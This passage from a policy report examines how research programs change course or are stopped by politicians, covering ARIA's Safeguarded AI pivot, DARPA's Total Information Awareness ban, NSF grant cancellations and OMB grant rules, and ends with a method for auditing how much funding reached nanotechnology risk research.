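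| Applications | Nobody would use it | Trials in areas such as power grids, supply chains and medicine |

Dalrymple thought success in any one area would be valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe advanced AI. Researchers would do the scaffolding in public, so that countries and companies could one day check proofs about each other's systems. A single secure organization would do the machine-learning work in secret, because Dalrymple worried that a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for harmful ones.

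The political aim was to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world had adequate defenses against "rogue AIs". In Dalrymple's simple game-theory model, their cooperation depended on how long they expected the restraint to last and how much of unrestricted AI's profit they expected to earn in the meantime. He put their current expectations at 30 years and 3%, which would leave none of them wanting to cooperate. A successful program would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and each would then cooperate if the others did. The numbers are rough assumptions, but the plan's dependence on having time is evident from them.

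### The change of November 2025

ARIA opened the competition for the main machine-learning award on June 25, 2025, with a deadline of October 1. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, to one UK nonprofit. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages, up to 40 of them on how the organization would run and govern itself. They also had to show evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award, and ARIA preferred applicants to have commitments from people they planned to hire. ARIA had paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals, but others could apply at their own expense.

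The call also asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, given both their own work and general progress in AI. ARIA's staff therefore knew that some of the improvement might come from outside the funded work, but they had not said how much outside progress would make the award unnecessary.

Dalrymple described the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on November 28, 2025. He had told Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized that this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, the chief executive, said "Great, let's do it" when they called him.

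According to Dalrymple, the approval took one conversation and one call. IARPA, by comparison, reviews its programs every six months with outside technical experts. ARIA's quick decision kept it from paying for work it no longer believed in, but gave people without a stake in the program little opportunity to object.

Dalrymple's reason was that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding, which it renamed tooling. It also widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents.

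ARIA changed the applications area next. It dropped the second round, which was to take two to four areas through to working products or pilots, and turned toward cybersecurity. ARIA let the first projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few of them, according to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

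ARIA gave a separate reason for this. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. In planning this, ARIA had assumed companies might not release high-risk models openly, and it concluded that this assumption had turned out to be false.

### The 2026 thesis

Dalrymple moved to an advisory role and Ammann became Programme Director. Her thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, came out in May 2026 under the same main title as his. In it, she gives two reasons for the change of course: "the pace of frontier AI progress has moved faster than expected", and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

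The first reason is well supported. As Ammann notes, an AI model had by then rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She gives no evidence for the second reason, and Dalrymple did not mention it in the November interview, but it is plausible. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, an agreement that requires a decade or more of restraint looks much harder to reach in time.

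Ammann instead starts from the problem that AI now writes software far faster than people can check it. The program's tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce software along with proofs that it meets its specification. A person would then review the specification and its assumptions instead of every line of code.

Cybersecurity comes first. In November Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. The precedent is DARPA's HACMS program, in which verified software running on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by expert testers. Formally verifying software used to take too much human work to be practical for large systems, and Ammann expects AI to change that. ARIA's current funding page shows that by December 2026 it was accepting cybersecurity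 proposals on a rolling basis. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks what they build.

Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple announced the change. HACMS is good evidence for the new direction regardless of who ran it. But managers tend to fund what they know, so it would have helped if ARIA had explained in more detail why it chose cybersecurity over the alternatives.

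### Adaptation or redirection?

Adapting a program means changing its method but keeping the problem it is meant to solve, whereas redirecting it changes the problem. Parliament named no problem, so Safeguarded AI can be judged only against the 2024 thesis.

| Original aim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Survives with more money; renamed from "scaffolding" to "tooling" |
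| Research on how the public should set acceptable risks | Survives |
| Better defenses against dangerous AI | Survives, and is now the main purpose |
| A dedicated organization to develop the machine learning | Dropped; ARIA expects commercial AI to supply much of it |
| A safe AI controller at work in a physical system such as a grid | Second funding round dropped; remains a possible later use |
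| The gatekeeper as a general way to deploy AI safely | Dropped as the program's goal, though parts survive in the tools |
| International agreement to use gatekeepers | Dropped; ARIA still hopes to change what experts think is possible |

Four questions help to distinguish adaptation from redirection here and in other programs:

- Would the new results make someone with the original worry more or less worried?
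- Can outsiders check the reason for the change, and does it favor the new work over the old?
- Did the manager drop the old work because it had failed, because someone else would do it, or because something else looked better?
- Will anyone still try to answer the original question?

The case for changing course is strongest for the machine-learning award, because spending £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to develop anyway would have been wasteful. ARIA kept the money in the program, moved it to tools that had been part of the plan from the start, and left the existing tool-builders' contracts alone. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis had also listed resilience against rogue AIs among its goals. Verified software for critical infrastructure would help with that, perhaps much sooner than a treaty would.

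Defenders of the change can also point out that a gatekeeper needs good tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, no matter who trains the AI. If the tools work, another group could build the rest later.

The first reason to call the change a redirection is that the proofs are about something different. Under the first thesis, a proof would have shown that an AI system running a power grid was unlikely to cause harm. A proof about a firewall shows that the firewall blocks the traffic it should. That would reassure someone who feared an AI-assisted attack on the grid, but not someone who feared the grid's own AI controller. NSF made a similar distinction when it excluded defense against attackers from its safe-AI call.

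Faster AI progress also supports the original aim in one respect, because it makes finding a way to restrain AI agents more urgent. Even if commercial models become excellent at finding proofs, companies may not train controllers that are easy to verify, or agree to use them. Dalrymple himself expected only "many" of the necessary abilities to arrive by default. The program had also hoped to create an international consensus by showing that gatekeepers worked, but ARIA gave up on that consensus before completing the demonstration.

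On balance, canceling the machine-learning award was adaptation, while the move to cybersecurity was mostly redirection, though toward a goal also in the original thesis. The move may well be a better use of the money. But success in cybersecurity will be little evidence of whether anyone can prove an AI agent safe before it acts, and Safeguarded AI no longer has a funded plan to answer that question in full. ARIA broke no instruction, and the freedom to make such changes was much of what Parliament had voted for.

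### How to change course well

A manager should write down at the start of a program what would end each part of it. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis listed open questions, such as whether strong enough machine-learning researchers would come to the UK, but no result that would lead ARIA to cancel the award. He could have written that ARIA would cancel it if commercial models passed a particular test before the deadline. Such a condition gives applicants warning and makes it harder for a manager to present a change of taste as a response to events. It should not be binding, since the most important developments may be unforeseen.

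ARIA had the means to set such a test. Its call required applicants to propose measures of progress for each of the four machine-learning objectives, along with the scores existing AI tools could achieve. The agency could still choose a few measures of its own and run new commercial models on them every six months. If the models improved as Dalrymple expected, that would support his decision. If they stalled on one objective, ARIA would know which part of the work still needed funding.

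The reasons for a change should be public, and specific enough for an outsider to dispute. ARIA did this fairly well: it published the interview within about two months of the application deadline, and later a complete new thesis with a link to the old one. It would have done better to publish Dalrymple's earlier expectations next to what the models achieved, and some evidence about the prospects for international agreement. Before a decision this large, someone with no stake in the program should spend a few days arguing against it. That would have taken ARIA very little time, since the award was not due to start until 2026.

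Applicants need fair treatment because they bear much of the loss when an agency cancels a call late. A team might have spent the summer writing 50 pages, raising conditional pledges of £3.6 million and asking people to consider leaving their jobs. An agency that has serious doubts should suspend a call before the deadline, even if it has not made a final decision. If it cancels later, it could pay a flat sum to everyone who submitted a complete proposal. Paying ten applicants £20,000 each would cost £200,000, or about 1% of the canceled award. In its new cybersecurity call, ARIA warns that it may pause the call, close it early or make no awards in a given round. This is honest but leaves the risk with applicants.

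Finally, the agency should keep a record of the aim it abandoned. Changes in naming can make this difficult. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in the first thesis and means applications in the second, so a reader who compares budgets by label would think the machine-learning area had survived. Ammann explains the renumbering in an appendix, and ARIA's funding page still lists the machine-learning area, marked as canceled. ARIA has also moved the whole program from the research theme "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", according to its *Funded projects*.

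A good record would fit on a page and state the original question, what the program learned about it, how much money went elsewhere, and what another funder would need to take up the question. Such a record matters more at ARIA than at most agencies because outsiders can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get its internal papers. The formal review is also not due until about 2033, by which time the people who made the decision will probably have left.

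## When politicians stop or retake control of research

ARIA's staff changed Safeguarded AI on their own initiative. Politicians can also force changes to a program by cutting off its money, canceling grants or taking over decisions that program managers used to make. Programs that begin in response to a public fear are especially vulnerable to this, because the fear may fade or shift to the research itself. A manager should plan for such intervention while designing the program, when precautions are easier to take.

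### Total Information Awareness

After the September 11 attacks, DARPA started a program called Total Information Awareness (TIA). People planning an attack leave traces in ordinary records, such as visa applications, plane tickets and purchases, and DARPA wanted software that could detect the pattern. The software would also have to search the records of many people who had done nothing wrong. John Poindexter, once President Reagan's national security adviser, oversaw the work as head of DARPA's new Information Awareness Office. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, DARPA requested about $53.8 million for TIA for fiscal 2004, not counting the separate programs that were to supply its components.

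By the end of 2002, critics on the left and right were calling Total Information Awareness (TIA) mass surveillance. In February 2003 Congress restricted its use and demanded a report within 90 days. DARPA (2003) delivered the report in May, by which time it had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness.

Despite the new name, the House passed a defense spending bill in July that limited deployment of TIA, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The Senate's bill went further and cut off the research. Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003) objected in *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* that this would end work on a potentially valuable tool before anyone knew whether it was useful. Late in July, two senators publicized another project of Poindexter's office, an online market where traders could have bet on events such as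 terrorist attacks. The Pentagon canceled it the next day, and Poindexter soon resigned. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who led the opposition to TIA, said the market gave him another reason to keep pressing, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

The final law, passed in September, mostly followed the Senate. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) sets out what happened to each part of the work:

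- Congress barred any agency from spending money on TIA, on a successor program, or on the components DARPA had developed for it.
- The negotiators from the two chambers told DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately.
- Four of the office's projects could continue at DARPA. One was about early warning of biological attacks, two were about wargaming, and one was about processing foreign speech and text.
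- A program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism could go ahead, with the details in a classified annex. Agencies could use the tools only for military operations abroad, or for intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

The foreign intelligence exemption left a large gap in the ban. *TIA Lives On* (Harris, 2006) revealed that parts of the program had survived. Two of them had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at the National Security Agency that later became part of IARPA. One was a $19 million contract to build TIA's prototype, now called "Basketball". The other, worth $3.7 million, was for tools to help analysts anticipate attacks and was renamed from "Genoa II" to "Topsail", according to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*. *NSA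 Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a description of the prototype as the "core architecture" that would have connected TIA's other tools. A Pentagon document quoted in *TIA Lives On* shows that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, a year after the ban, and describes it in the same words as the original TIA contract.

The law that ordered the government to end TIA also allowed a classified program with similar aims, so PR Watch's conclusion that the government had "merely moved and renamed" TIA is too simple. But outsiders can't check whether the annex covered these two contracts, and a member of Congress who read only the public text could easily have thought the vote would end all of TIA.

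Congress was worried about privacy, but its ban also ended DARPA's research on how to protect it. The Pentagon's director of research and engineering told the DoD Inspector General that DARPA's work on TIA included research into privacy safeguards. None of the four projects that survived at DARPA was about privacy.

### Political science and the Coburn restriction

Ten years later Congress restricted a much smaller program, for reasons unrelated to fear. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, thought NSF's political science program was a waste of money. It spent roughly $10 million a year, some of it on subjects such as public attitudes toward the Senate filibuster. In March 2013 the Senate accepted his amendment to a spending bill by voice vote. The amendment stopped NSF from running the program except for projects that its director certified as "promoting national security or the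 economic interests of the United States". The director also had to publish a reason for each certification.

NSF staff asked review panels to comment on whether each proposal met either condition. This gave applicants a strong incentive to add a passage on security or the economy, much as Pentagon researchers had written statements of military relevance under the Mansfield Amendment. Staff were also cautious, and that summer NSF canceled the program's next round of grants, so even scholars whose work might have qualified could not apply.

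The amendment restricted only one NSF program, so political scientists could still apply to others. The restriction lapsed after about ten months, when Congress left it out of the next full-year spending law in January 2014.

In 2020 NSF replaced the political science program with two others, "Accountable Institutions and Behavior" and "Security and Preparedness". NSF said this reflected changes in the field. The second name is close to the wording of Coburn's exception, but the six-year gap makes it hard to say how much the restriction influenced the decision.

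### The misinformation grants

NSF could claim a stronger mandate for misinformation research than for political science, because Congress had passed the IOGAN Act in 2020. By the time a House panel subpoenaed the agency in February 2024, Republicans were calling the work censorship. That month, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report that focused on four teams from Track F, NSF's $39 million program. The teams at the University of Wisconsin and the nonprofit Meedan had each won up to $5.75 million over both phases. The most damaging evidence came from a University of Michigan team with a $750,000 award, whose pitch offered social media companies a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

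On April 18, 2025, NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech, and began canceling grants the same day. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, said the first batch included 402 grants worth $233 million. The group described all 402 as diversity grants, and many were about diversity in science rather than misinformation, so the total is a poor guide to how much misinformation research NSF ended. A month later, The New York Times reported that "scores" of misinformation grants had been canceled across several agencies.

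The cancellations also included work that few of the critics had complained about, such as the Rochester Institute of Technology tool for detecting fabricated videos. In 2021, NSF had made deepfakes part of a broad effort on trust and misinformation. That breadth helped staff fund what they thought important, but it may have made detection research easier to cancel along with projects that rated what people said online.

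Congress had voted to end TIA and to restrict political science, but the administration cancelled these grants without a congressional vote. The law still required support for research on manipulated content.

### Political appointees and the choice of grants

On August 7, 2025, President Trump extended this kind of control to grants that agencies had not yet made. Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, required each agency to have a senior political appointee review new solicitations and awards. Where applicable, awards had to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities." Peer reviewers could still give advice, but the appointees were not to defer routinely to others' recommendations. The order also required agencies to write grant terms letting them end an award that no longer served their priorities.

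In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed a rule to write much of this into the regulations for all federal grants. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Understanding the OMB's Proposed Rule on Guidance for Federal Financial Assistance* traces several of its provisions to the 2025 order. According to the University of Michigan, senior appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and agencies would have more freedom to end awards. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *OMB issues proposed rule updating requirements for federal financial assistance* (2026) notes that an appointee's designee could also do the review. In a large agency, the person who overrules a program officer might therefore not be an appointee.

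In its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) says it aims to make grants more transparent and hold recipients to account. Critics expect the opposite. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* argues that nobody could review an appointee's decision, so an official could punish a university by rejecting its proposal and say only that the proposal did not advance the president's priorities. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but its objection follows from how the rule would work and doesn't assume anything about this president's motives.

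Congress has temporarily blocked OMB's grantmaking rule. *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the House voted 370–48 for a stopgap spending bill that bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a substantially similar one, before December 11, 2026. In June, House Republicans had twice rejected attempts to block it. The public submitted about 497,000 comments, and Congress was still negotiating in early December over whether to extend the block, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. If the block lapses, OMB could publish a final rule, which generally could not take effect for another 30 days. NSF has proposed its own changes to grant rules, including those on ending awards, and Zhang reports that it is unclear whether the block covers them.

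The Senate's spending bills for fiscal 2027 would protect NSF's money better than its independence. They would give the agency about $8.83 billion, slightly more than in 2026. In the accompanying report language, senators reject a White House plan to abolish the social science directorate, set requirements for the timely release of solicitations, and complain that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to directorates. But the bills neither repeal nor pause the OMB rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation campaigns against the rule, so it had reason to mention any stronger safeguard. Report language is also weaker than law, and the administration ignored the limit on directorate cuts even though it was in the 2026 spending law itself.

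NSF's program officers now need less outside review to recommend an award, but a political appointee can now refuse their recommendation, and NSF can cancel the award later. An officer who expects a refusal will probably steer applicants away from a risky subject before they write a proposal, and this steering won't appear in any list of canceled grants.

Democrats, who won the House in the November 2026 elections, may reduce staff discretion further. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee, wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). Her colleague Deborah Ross said Congress would have to give the administration "much less discretion". They want to constrain the White House, but a law that dictates how NSF spends its money would also bind its program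 officers.

### What happened to IARPA

IARPA has survived large cuts at its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced ODNI 2.0, a reorganization meant to shrink the office by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025). MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that more than 500 people had already left. Gabbard also closed two of the office's research bodies, the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group, which a fact sheet quoted by Defense One (2025) accused of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence products".

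Her acting successor, Bill Pulte, went further. He removed about 50 people within days in June 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, and by late July he was on his fifth round of dismissals. Pulte did not say how many people lost their jobs in that round, DiMolfetta notes, and ODNI has not published a figure for IARPA.

IARPA still has a permanent director, Russell Miller, who took over in December 2025, and it appointed a deputy in August 2026. Acting heads run both of its research offices, according to IARPA's *Leadership*. The agency is also still starting programs, including five released in April 2026 that use AI to extract information from sources such as satellite imagery and online videos. IARPA stresses how quickly these five should deliver useful results. In the summer it opened a marketplace where companies can offer technology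 every month until July 2027. Agencies can browse offers that IARPA has already vetted and move toward a contract without starting a new competition, according to *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026).

These changes favor work that is nearly ready to use. The marketplace emphasizes AI security, so TrojAI's subject has not disappeared. But a company with a product to sell has little reason to spend years, as TrojAI did, building test cases for a threat that nobody has yet seen in real use.

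Congress still seems to want such research. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would require IARPA to study how the spy agencies' use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation, and what might happen when their AI systems interact with an adversary's. IARPA would report its findings to the intelligence committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3, but it is not yet law. Both requirements address a real worry and specify who should receive the findings, which is more than the IOGAN Act did for NSF. It is unclear whether IARPA still has enough people to do the work well.

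### When ending a program is a correction

Elected politicians are entitled to stop paying for research, and they may see a danger that staff have overlooked, so not every reversal is an attack on science. The DoD Inspector General found no privacy violation in TIA but concluded that DARPA should have dealt with the risk of government abuse earlier, because otherwise the Pentagon might pay for a system it could never deploy. The Pentagon's director of research and engineering replied that DARPA had used only intelligence and synthetic data, and DARPA's own director said that no rule required a formal privacy assessment. Both points may be true, but they would hardly reassure someone who feared what the finished system would do.

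The complaint about misinformation research also has some merit, because people can reasonably object when their government pays for software that rates what they say, even if the software is accurate. Five Republican senators make a related argument in the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 report, accusing the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office of drifting into domestic matters when it took part in the short-lived Disinformation Governance Board. Democrats, for their part, do not oppose every cut at ODNI. According to MeriTalk, two of their leaders on intelligence told Pulte that there was room for "responsible reductions", but that an acting director should not make large ones without consulting Congress.

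A reversal is easier to defend if legislators vote on it, say what they object to, and spare work that does not share the fault. The TIA ban met the first two conditions fairly well and the third only partly, since it spared four projects but not the privacy research. Congress also voted for the Coburn restriction, but "economic interests" is so vague that meeting the restriction depended mainly on how well applicants could write. The 2025 cancellations are the hardest to defend, because Congress did not vote on them and they ended at least one project that a law in force had encouraged.

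Legislators should also match the remedy to the objection. If they fear what an agency would do with a technology, they can ban its use and let the research continue, as the House proposed for TIA. The Senate's harsher approach is also defensible, because agencies find it hard to leave a working system unused, and a future Congress might lift the ban after the next attack.

### How managers protect a program, and what it costs

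Program managers have several ways to make a program harder to kill. Each has a price, and the public pays part of it.

| Protection | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral name | Gives opponents less to attack | Voters and legislators can't tell what the program does |
| Several sponsors | One can continue if another withdraws | Slower decisions, and no single sponsor answers for the result |
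| Early users | Someone inside government will defend the work | Research drifts toward what the users need now |
| Open data and code | Others can carry on after a cancellation | Upkeep, privacy risks, and help for adversaries |

A neutral name works best when a program has it from the start. Eight years after the scandal over the terrorism betting market, IARPA started its forecasting tournament under the name Aggregative Contingent Estimation, which was unlikely to upset anyone. IARPA may not have chosen the name for that reason, and a tournament without real-money bets was also less offensive. DARPA changed "Total Information Awareness" to "Terrorism Information Awareness" after the public had made up its mind, and Congress wrote both names into the ban. A bland name may also fail to protect a program for long. NSF dropped its political science program's name in 2020, but the White House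 still tried to abolish the whole directorate six years later.

Outside sponsors can rescue a program only if they have their own money and their own reasons to want it. ARDA could take over parts of TIA because the intelligence agencies had a separate budget. An outside donor paid for a quarter of NSF's safe-AI program and might have supported some of the grantees if NSF had withdrawn. But a sponsor that rescues a program will expect a say in its purpose, and its concerns may differ from the legislature's.

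TIA also had early users. The DoD Inspector General notes that DARPA was testing TIA's tools with intelligence agencies while the research was still going on, which probably helps explain why two parts of the program continued elsewhere. Similar pressure is visible at IARPA today, where leaders facing cuts emphasize quick delivery. This is a sensible way to preserve an agency, but it is poorly suited to studying a danger that has not arrived, because nobody can use the results yet.

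Publishing data and code may be the best of the four protections for civilian research. TrojAI's test models were useful to researchers outside the program, and anyone who has a copy can keep working on them whatever happens to IARPA. But a manager has to release material during the program, because a canceled team may have no money left to clean up its files. Publication may not be possible for research on surveillance or attacks.

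The most serious effect of these tactics is the loss of public accountability. While TIA was at DARPA, the agency had to explain it in a public report, and the inspector general examined its handling of privacy. After parts of it moved to ARDA, the public learned little until Harris's article more than two years later. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside* adds that funding often continued under the same contracts and that the new names were apparently meant to hide what the projects were. TIA's opponents could no longer tell whether anyone was enforcing the limits they had won.

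Very few people in Congress can oversee classified research, and those who can may be unable to change it. In 2026 Wyden, who had helped end TIA, filed two amendments on secret intelligence activities that troubled him. The chairman ruled that Wyden had missed a deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that he could not discuss the activities with his colleagues.

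A manager can avoid some of this by publicly addressing the likely objection before opponents raise it. The DoD Inspector General recommended that TIA undergo a privacy assessment before any more research, and that an official examine each technology's effect on privacy. If DARPA had done this in 2002, it might have kept more of the program in the open, or learned sooner that the public would not accept it. Such a review takes time and gives critics material to quote, but it is better than giving the program a bland name because it might fix what people are afraid of.

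## Checking whether the money reached the stated problem

Outsiders can learn little from a program's name about what it pays for, but most civilian agencies publish a title, an amount and a short abstract for each award. A legislative aide can use these to estimate how much of an appropriation went to the problem that worried the legislature. Government officials, auditors and an independent scientist made such estimates for US research on the risks of nanotechnology in fiscal 2006. Their totals ranged from $12.8 million to $68 million, mostly because they disagreed about what should count.

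### Steps an outside analyst can follow

1. Copy out the sentence that created the mandate, and write down the question it was meant to answer. If the sponsors had different worries, as Johnson and Lucas did about deepfakes, write a question for each.
2. List every award the agency counts toward the mandate, with its amount, start date and abstract. If the agency has no such list, build one from its award database and say so.
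3. Write coding rules, which are short definitions of what counts, with an example on either side of each line. Include a rule for large centers that work on the problem only part of the time.
4. Have two people rate every abstract separately, without seeing each other's ratings.
5. Compare the projects that count with the same teams' earlier grants and papers, and mark those that would probably have gone ahead anyway.
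6. Report a low, a middle and a high total, and publish the rating of every award.

The analyst should finish the question and the rules before reading the awards, because they may otherwise be tempted to stretch a rule to fit an interesting project. A good rule is based on the test suggested earlier, whether the result could give the legislature reason to worry more or less, regardless of the project's vocabulary. In the hypothetical program on cloned voices, a detector for live calls passes, but speech recognition in noisy rooms fails even if the abstract mentions fraud.

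One person can sort a handful of awards, such as NSF's first 11 safe-AI grants, but a second reader shows how much the result depends on who did the sorting. Simple agreement makes the readers look better than they are. Suppose each of two people decides that 30 of 100 abstracts count, and they give the same answer on 86. If they had picked 30 abstracts each at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

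(0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually consider 0.67 decent. If kappa is much below 0.6, the two readers should rewrite the rules and try again on fresh abstracts. At ten minutes an abstract, rating 120 awards would take each reader about 20 hours.

### Nanotechnology's risks: the first count

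Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of billionths of a meter. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful in products such as sunscreens and drugs. Particles that small may also get inside cells, and some may pass from the blood into the brain.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal agencies' nanotechnology work but has no research budget of its own. It reported that in fiscal 2006 the agencies spent $37.7 million on research into nanotechnology's risks, about 3% of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology. This figure included only projects whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address the risks. NSF accounted for $21 million of it, or 56%. When critics called for more risk research that year, the director of the initiative's coordination office pointed to a projected $38 million, according to Physics Today.

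Five senators, including Ron Wyden, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to look into it. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) covers the five agencies that reported 96% of the money. Staff independently reviewed each project, using abstracts, grant applications and similar documents. They discussed doubtful cases with the agency and changed their assessments if it gave them good evidence.

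| Agency | Projects reported | Money reported | Projects mainly about risk | Money for those projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 66 | $21.1 million | 46 | $14.7 million |
| NIH | 18 | $5.6 million | 18 | $5.6 million |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | 23 | $4.3 million | 21 | $4.2 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | $3.6 million | 10 | $3.6 million |
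| NIST | 2 | $2.4 million | 2 | $2.4 million |
| Total | 119 | $37.0 million | 97 | $30.5 million |

22 of the 119 projects, with about 18% of the money, did not belong in the total. Nearly all of the error came from NSF, where 30% of the money was in the wrong category, compared with less than 1% at the other four agencies together. Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to solve environmental problems, for example by filtering water or cleaning up soil, rather than studying whether nanotechnology caused any.

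Many of the 22 projects were in the risk category for an innocent reason. They had started under a separate heading for research on environmental improvement, which the agencies used until 2004. The initiative then dropped that heading, and program managers told GAO that they had moved the projects to the risk category because it was the closest one left. The White House budget office reviewed only totals, so it could not have noticed the move.

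The official figure also missed some relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has no specific research budget, had paid for 15 studies of nanomaterials out of its operating funds over four years, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. An analyst who only removes projects from an agency's list will therefore undercount the relevant work.

### A longer list and a stricter reader

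In February 2008 the government published a second, much larger figure for the same year. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* puts the total at $68 million for 246 projects. This time the agencies also counted work that supported risk research without being mainly about risk, such as measuring instruments and safety testing of new medical treatments. Denison (2008), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, welcomed the list as the first to give project details, with links to the abstracts.

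Some entries had only a speculative connection to nanotechnology. One was an implantable system for recording data from sleeping mice, justified on the grounds that researchers might combine it with other techniques, which "may involve nanoparticles". Another was a diabetes project that might lead to imaging studies that might apply at the nanoscale.

Andrew Maynard had co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's risks before becoming chief science advisor to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, his testimony to the House science committee, rated the projects from their abstracts on a four-level scale:

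- High: all or most of the project is explicitly about risks to health, safety or the environment, such as a study of how toxic a particular nanomaterial is.
- Substantial: the project is about an application or basic science, but has a substantial and explicit bearing on risk. An instrument that researchers could use both to develop products and to test hazards would qualify.
- Some: the project may produce useful data on hazards along the way, as when researchers develop a treatment.
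- Marginal: the project adds slightly to what people know about risk, such as a new microscope technique with some attempt to apply it to hazards.

He counted only 62 of the 246 projects as highly relevant, and those 62 had $12.8 million in funding. His group's own inventory included risk research missing from the government's list. The table compares all the totals.

| What counts | Fiscal 2006 total |
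|---|---|
| Government's long list, including supporting work | $68 million |
| Maynard's wider inventory, high or substantial relevance | $37.8 million |
| Government's "primary purpose" total | $37.7 million |
| GAO's corrected total for five agencies | $30.5 million |
| Government's long list, high or substantial relevance | $28.9 million |
| Maynard's wider inventory, high relevance only | $20.4 million |
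| Government's long list, high relevance only | $12.8 million |

The government's first figure, $37.7 million, was almost the same as the total for the top two ratings in the wider inventory. This was probably a coincidence, since the two lists contained different projects, but it suggests that the figure was defensible under a fairly generous definition. The $68 million was harder to defend as a measure of risk research.

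Ratings of NSF's work depended heavily on the reader, even though GAO and Maynard both read carefully and worked mainly from short descriptions. GAO accepted 46 of the agency's 66 projects. Maynard put 12 of the 65 NSF entries on the government's long list in his top category and nine in the next. The two sets of projects may not match exactly, and Maynard's standard was stricter.

Both sides had a stake in the count. Maynard had argued since 2006 that the government should spend at least $50 million a year on targeted risk research, and a low count helped his case. But he published a rating for every project, so anyone can dispute his judgments. For example, the second-largest sum in his top category, $948,159, went to a program on "border asthma", and a critic could ask how much of that program concerned nanomaterials. The annex also lists 69 highly relevant projects rather than 62, apparently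 because it includes some that agencies did not fund in 2006 or that were not specifically about engineered materials. It gives no funding figure for 16 of the 69.

His annex also shows why a rule for large centers is necessary. It lists the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory at $28.6 million, but the government's total for all 78 instrument projects, including the laboratory, was only $26.6 million. The agencies must therefore have counted only part of the laboratory's budget. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, staff members estimated such parts by "best-guess". The published list gives the projects but not the amount counted for each, so outsiders could not check the estimates.

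### How the agencies replied

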